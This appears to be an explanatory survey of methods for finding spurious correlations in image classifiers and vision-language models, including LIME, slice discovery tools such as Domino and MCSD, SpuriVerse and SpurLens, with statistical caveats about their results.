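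Bennette and colleagues removed only the black cats from the training data, which made black fur a sure sign of a dog but pale fur only a weak sign of a cat. Their first six errors were all dogs with light fur or on a light background. How surprising this is depends on what share of dogs fit that broad description, which the paper doesn't give. If half of them do, six random dogs would all fit it about 2% of the time. If 80% do, that rises to 26%.

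Bennette and colleagues also used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image influenced a prediction. As Stock and Cisse describe in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), LIME divides the image into patches (super-pixels) and makes many copies with random patches switched off (1,000 in their experiments). It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present. Copies closer to the original count for more. The patches with the largest positive weights in this formula seem to support the predicted class.

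For some of the six dogs, LIME found no patch above its importance threshold. For the others, the patches that most supported "cat" were light in colour. In another photograph, the classifier seemed to call a dog a cat because of a pale human hand. After a small change to the image, the classifier switched to "dog", and LIME highlighted the dog's dark nose.

These results fit the planted bias, but LIME doesn't test colour directly. A pale patch may also contain an ear or the edge of a face, and switching it off removes both the shape and the colour. Recolouring the patch would separate the two. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, cite earlier work in which some explanation tools produced plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that people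 who inspect such explanations by hand are prone to confirmation bias. Researchers who have removed the black cats themselves are especially likely to notice light patches.

An experiment by Stock and Cisse suggests that these explanations can be persuasive. They altered photographs slightly so that a network misclassified them, then asked people whether the network's label was relevant to the image. People agreed with 22% of the labels when they saw the whole image, and with 31% when they saw only the eight patches that LIME rated most important. Stock and Cisse see this as a benefit because the patches sometimes revealed a real object that people had overlooked. But in other cases, showing only the patches just hid the context that made the label look wrong. A user looking for the cause of an error should therefore see the whole image as well.

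Stock and Cisse also discovered the classifier that mistook street lights against a blue sky for traffic lights, a bias that nobody had planted. Presumably, many of the traffic lights in the training photographs were against a blue sky. Bansal and Weld's striped tabbies near a cage may reflect another unplanted bias, but five images are too few to show whether the stripes, the cage or neither misled the classifier.

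### Why the errors need to be varied

A group of similar errors usually points to at most one correlation. If pale fur and cage bars both mislead a classifier, a search that returns 20 pale chihuahuas won't show the user that the bars are also a problem. After fixing the problem with pale fur, the user may wrongly conclude that the classifier is safe.

Variety also helps to identify the cause within one group. Suppose all 20 chihuahuas are lying on white sofas. The classifier might be reacting to the fur, the sofa, the size of the animal or the indoor light, and 20 more such photographs would not help to distinguish these causes. A pale dog on dark grass and a black dog on snow would help much more. If the classifier gets only the pale dog wrong, fur is the more likely cause, and if it gets only the black dog wrong, the background is. Testing this takes a few images of each kind, since any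 single error could have another cause.

Once the user suspects that a particular feature causes the errors, the most useful images to label are those that distinguish it from other possible causes, including images that the classifier probably gets right.

### Shared features with other explanations

Some apparent errors are correct predictions with a wrong or incomplete label. Stock and Cisse took every ImageNet validation image that a ResNet-101 network had misclassified and showed it to five people with the predicted class. For 39.8% of these images, all five said the class was relevant. Counting a prediction as correct when four of the five people agreed with it lowers the network's error rate from 22.7% to 9.5%. Many of the photographs contained more than one object. For example, "wing" is a reasonable label for a photograph of an airliner, but ImageNet allows only one correct answer.

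"Relevant" is a lower standard than "correct", so the true error rate is probably between the two figures. Still, a user who collects such errors could easily mistake a labelling problem for a bias. A simple precaution is to ask the oracle both what each image shows and whether the predicted label also fits.

Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred ImageNet photographs in which a network seemed to rely on something other than the labelled object. They often found a problem with the image or its annotation. Some objects, such as ping-pong balls, were so small that the network could hardly have used them. Some classes, such as "typewriter keyboard" and "space bar", were nearly indistinguishable. For "rapeseed", the annotators had marked a few plants in one photograph and the entire field in another.

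Rare subgroups are harder to distinguish from spurious correlations. A classifier may fail on photographs taken at night simply because it has seen few of them, without relying on any misleading feature. When Lakkaraju and colleagues left white dogs out of the training data, they made white dogs unfamiliar and also made white fur a perfect sign of a cat, so either effect could explain the errors. The training data of Bennette and colleagues did include pale dogs, so unfamiliarity is less likely to explain why the classifier called some of them cats.

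The distinction affects the remedy. More photographs of white dogs would help in both cases, but a classifier that relies on colour may also fail on black cats, and the added photographs would not fix that.

### Slice discovery

A slice is a group of images that share a describable property and on which the classifier does unusually badly. Slice discovery methods automate the first two or three steps of the inference. They start with a fully labeled set of images, and most look for groups of similar images on which the classifier makes many errors. They use validation images because a modern network makes very few errors on its training images.

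Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, represents each image by its features in CLIP or a similar model of images and text. It assumes that the images come from several groups, each with its own region of the feature space and its own mix of true and predicted labels. If a bird detector reports birds in pictures of empty sky, these pictures form a group because they look alike and share the true label "no bird" and the predicted label "bird". Domino then searches for a phrase whose features match those of the group.

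Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of settings. It therefore missed most of the known weaknesses, even with a fully labelled dataset.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared four methods on dcbench, a public set of 886 such settings, all with images:

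- **Spotlight** looks for a point in feature space surrounded by errors and returns the images closest to it.
- **Domino** works as described above.
- **PlaneSpot** compresses the features to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence and divides the images into groups.
- **Manifold-compactness slice discovery (MCSD)**, their own method, links each image to its ten nearest neighbours. It then selects a set of images with a high total loss and many links within the set.

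The loss measures how badly the classifier did on an image. With two classes and the most common formula, the loss of an error equals its reward in the facility-location utility, so confident errors count the most. MCSD doesn't just pick the worst errors, because it also counts the links between images. Suppose it has to choose four images and gives one point per link. Four unrelated errors with a loss of 3 each score 12. Four images with losses of 3, 3, 2 and 0 that are all neighbours of each other have 12 links and score 8 + 12 = 20. MCSD therefore prefers the second set, even though the classifier got the image with a loss of 0 right.

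In dcbench, the researchers created 520 slices by planting a correlation between two facial attributes, 118 by making a subgroup rare, and 248 by adding wrong labels to a subgroup. The table shows what percentage of the ten images that best fit a method's slice belonged to the slice the researchers had created.

| Method | Correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
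| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD was clearly the best in all three columns. But even its correlation slices averaged fewer than five correct images out of ten, so a person would often struggle to recognise the planted feature. For the two best methods, correlations were harder to find than the other causes, possibly because the correlation slices used faces and the others used ImageNet photographs. The scores may also be slightly too low, because a method gets no credit for finding a real weakness that nobody planted.

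Yu and colleagues also applied MCSD to a network that predicts whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, this time without planting a bias. The network recognised 76.4% of blond people overall, but only 33.8% of those in one slice that MCSD found. All the sampled images from that slice showed men, which suggests that the network associated blond hair with women. When the researchers added blond men from the validation set and images from a second slice to the training data, accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random images raised it to only 42.4%, so the slices were a useful source of training data. The improvement doesn't show that the network relied on gender, however, because extra photographs of blond men would also help if it had just been trained on too few of them.

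### Describing the images first

Groups of neighbouring images may share no property that a person can name, and automatic descriptions of them can be nonsensical. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) repeats an example from earlier work, "a photo of skiing at sandal". HiBug2 instead describes the images before grouping them. A language model that can process images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and then tags every image. The method goes through the combinations of tags and reports those on which the classifier does badly, so every slice has a readable description.

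Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to five kinds of bear from ImageNet. It returned 1,086 error slices for ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for a similar model, BLIP. One slice suggested that ResNet-18 confused white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears.

Such large numbers can overstate how many real weaknesses a classifier has. To be counted, a slice needed only ten images and an accuracy more than 20 percentage points below the average. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, about 330 of every 10,000 ten-image slices meet this condition by chance. Many slices also overlap, so one real weakness can appear under dozens of descriptions. A user should check that an interesting slice also has low accuracy on new images before looking for the cause.

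Comparing models can help show whether errors come from a spurious correlation or from difficult images. Chen and colleagues compared each model's worst tenth of slices and found an overlap of 86% for four models that locate objects in street scenes, but only 31% for the three bear classifiers. They conclude that the street scenes include images that are hard for any model, while the bear classifiers' errors depend more on their training data. Someone who has bought a classifier could run a second one on the same images. If both fail on a slice, the images may be difficult, although two classifiers with similar training data could also have learned the same correlation.

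Medical images often come with written reports. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use chest X-rays together with their reports and technical data. The method explains a slice by comparing its reports with those of correctly classified images from the same class, as step 3 requires, and listing the words that are more typical of the errors.

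In one test, researchers planted a correlation between medical devices, such as tubes, and the absence of a collapsed lung. On average, 47% of all misclassified images had the planted feature. Among the ten images that best fit the slice, the share was 57% when the method used only the X-rays and 64% when it also used the technical data. The words typical of the slice included "tube" and "line". When the planted cause was wrong labels, grouping the errors by the X-rays alone did no better than taking all the errors together.

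In that test, the most typical word was "portable", but the planted feature was a frontal view. Portable X-ray machines usually take frontal views, so a user who didn't know the planted feature might have concluded that portable machines caused the errors. A feature that errors share may only be correlated with their cause.

All these methods need far more labels than a budgeted search. The validation set of faces had 19,867 labelled images, and even the small tests by Liu and colleagues used 300 at a time. A budgeted search followed by a person's guess can substitute for the first two steps. The user can then test the guess on images selected for that purpose.

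### Testing a suspected cue

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, went all the way from a set of errors to a test of their cause. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and started with errors made by one of them, GPT-4o. In one example, the image shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. They first used GPT-4o to flag which of its errors might be due to a spurious cue, and people then reviewed the flagged errors.

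For each remaining error, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For the umbrella, all 20 images would show sunny weather, but only ten would include an umbrella. They kept the cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 |
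| GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o suspects a spurious cue | 1,717 |
| People agree | 194 |
| The generated images confirm the cue | 124 |

More than a third of the cues that people had accepted failed the final test. This is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds plausible. Some of the cues that failed may still have been real, if the generated images were easier to classify than the original photographs.

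The test can also confirm a cue that has no effect, because each group has only ten images. If a model answers half the questions correctly with or without the cue, a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction occurs by chance 13% of the time, and testing three models gives three opportunities for this error. The error is less likely at higher accuracy, with a chance of about 3% per model at 90%.

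Some of the confirmed cues are clearly spurious correlations, such as ski poles that lead a model to label a walking person as skiing. Others are closer to ordinary confusion, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

Fifteen models, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about the generated images that contained the cues. The best, o4-mini, was right 51% of the time, compared with 82% on ordinary questions and 41% for random guessing. Training another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of these images raised its accuracy from 35% to 78% on cues it had not seen, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Umbrellas often do indicate rain, so a model that stops relying on them can lose accuracy on ordinary questions.

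Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested cues on existing photographs. For each type of object, a language model suggests things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranks the photographs by how clearly each suggested cue is present. The method then compares a model's answers on the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. It does this separately for photographs with and without the object. The results for fire hydrants and the model Llama-3.2 show why both comparisons are useful:

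| | Street scene | Other surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph contains a hydrant | Model sees it 96% of the time | Model sees it 83% of the time |
| Photograph contains no hydrant | Model reports one 7 times as often as in other surroundings | Model rarely reports one |

The street makes the model more likely to report a hydrant whether or not there is one. Unfamiliarity with hydrants in warehouses could explain why the model misses them there (top row), but not why it reports absent hydrants on streets (bottom row). The pattern was common. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88% of objects when the strongest cue was present and 68% when it was absent. It reported objects that weren't there in 11% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

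These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest gap for each object. If 20 suggested cues had no effect and a model recognised 80% of the objects, the largest gap between two groups of 100 photographs would still be about ten points on average. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline and found that chance alone didn't explain them.

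SpurLens also doesn't change the cue within a photograph. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and any of these could make it harder to see. Generated pairs, as in SpuriVerse, allow more control but may not look like real photographs. For a user with a small budget, ranking is more practical. If the errors suggest that pale fur causes them, software can rank the dogs by paleness, and the user can label 25 from each end of the ranking.

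### Cues behind correct predictions

Kang and colleagues tested individual parts of an image without first guessing the cue. They used vision transformers that divide each image into 196 small squares called tokens. The method removes one token at a time and records how much the probability of the correct class falls. Unlike LIME, it doesn't have to fill the gap with grey, because a transformer can process an image with a token missing.

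ImageNet provides a box around the labelled object in each image. The main score divides the largest drop in probability from removing a token outside the box by the largest drop from removing one inside it. If the largest drops are 0.12 for a piece of sky and 0.08 for a piece of the object, the score is 1.5. A score above 1 suggests that the network relied on something outside the object.

Some of the highest scores came from photographs in which the network relied on a watermark. The score also depended on how the network had been trained. Among three networks with the same architecture, the average score on images that all three classified correctly was 0.64 for one trained with labels in the usual way and 0.35 for DINO, which had first learned from unlabelled images. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine which cues a network will use.

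On images that at least one network got wrong, the same two averages were higher, at 0.94 and 0.83. Among misclassified images, those with a confidence below 25% had the highest scores, so these results aren't evidence that confident errors depend especially on the background. But the score is poorly suited to this question because it follows the probability of the correct class, not what made the network predict the wrong one.

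The method can also miss a cue that covers many tokens. If a network relies on blue sky, removing one token of sky changes little because the rest remains. The method also requires a transformer and a bounding box around every object, so it cannot be used on most purchased classifiers.

Several classes had high scores even though all three networks classified the images correctly. For "ping-pong ball", the averages were between 3.2 and 4.8. The networks probably recognised the table or the players instead of the tiny ball. A search for errors cannot reveal this if every table in the pool appears with a ball. The user would have to add photographs in which they don't appear together, such as a table with no ball.
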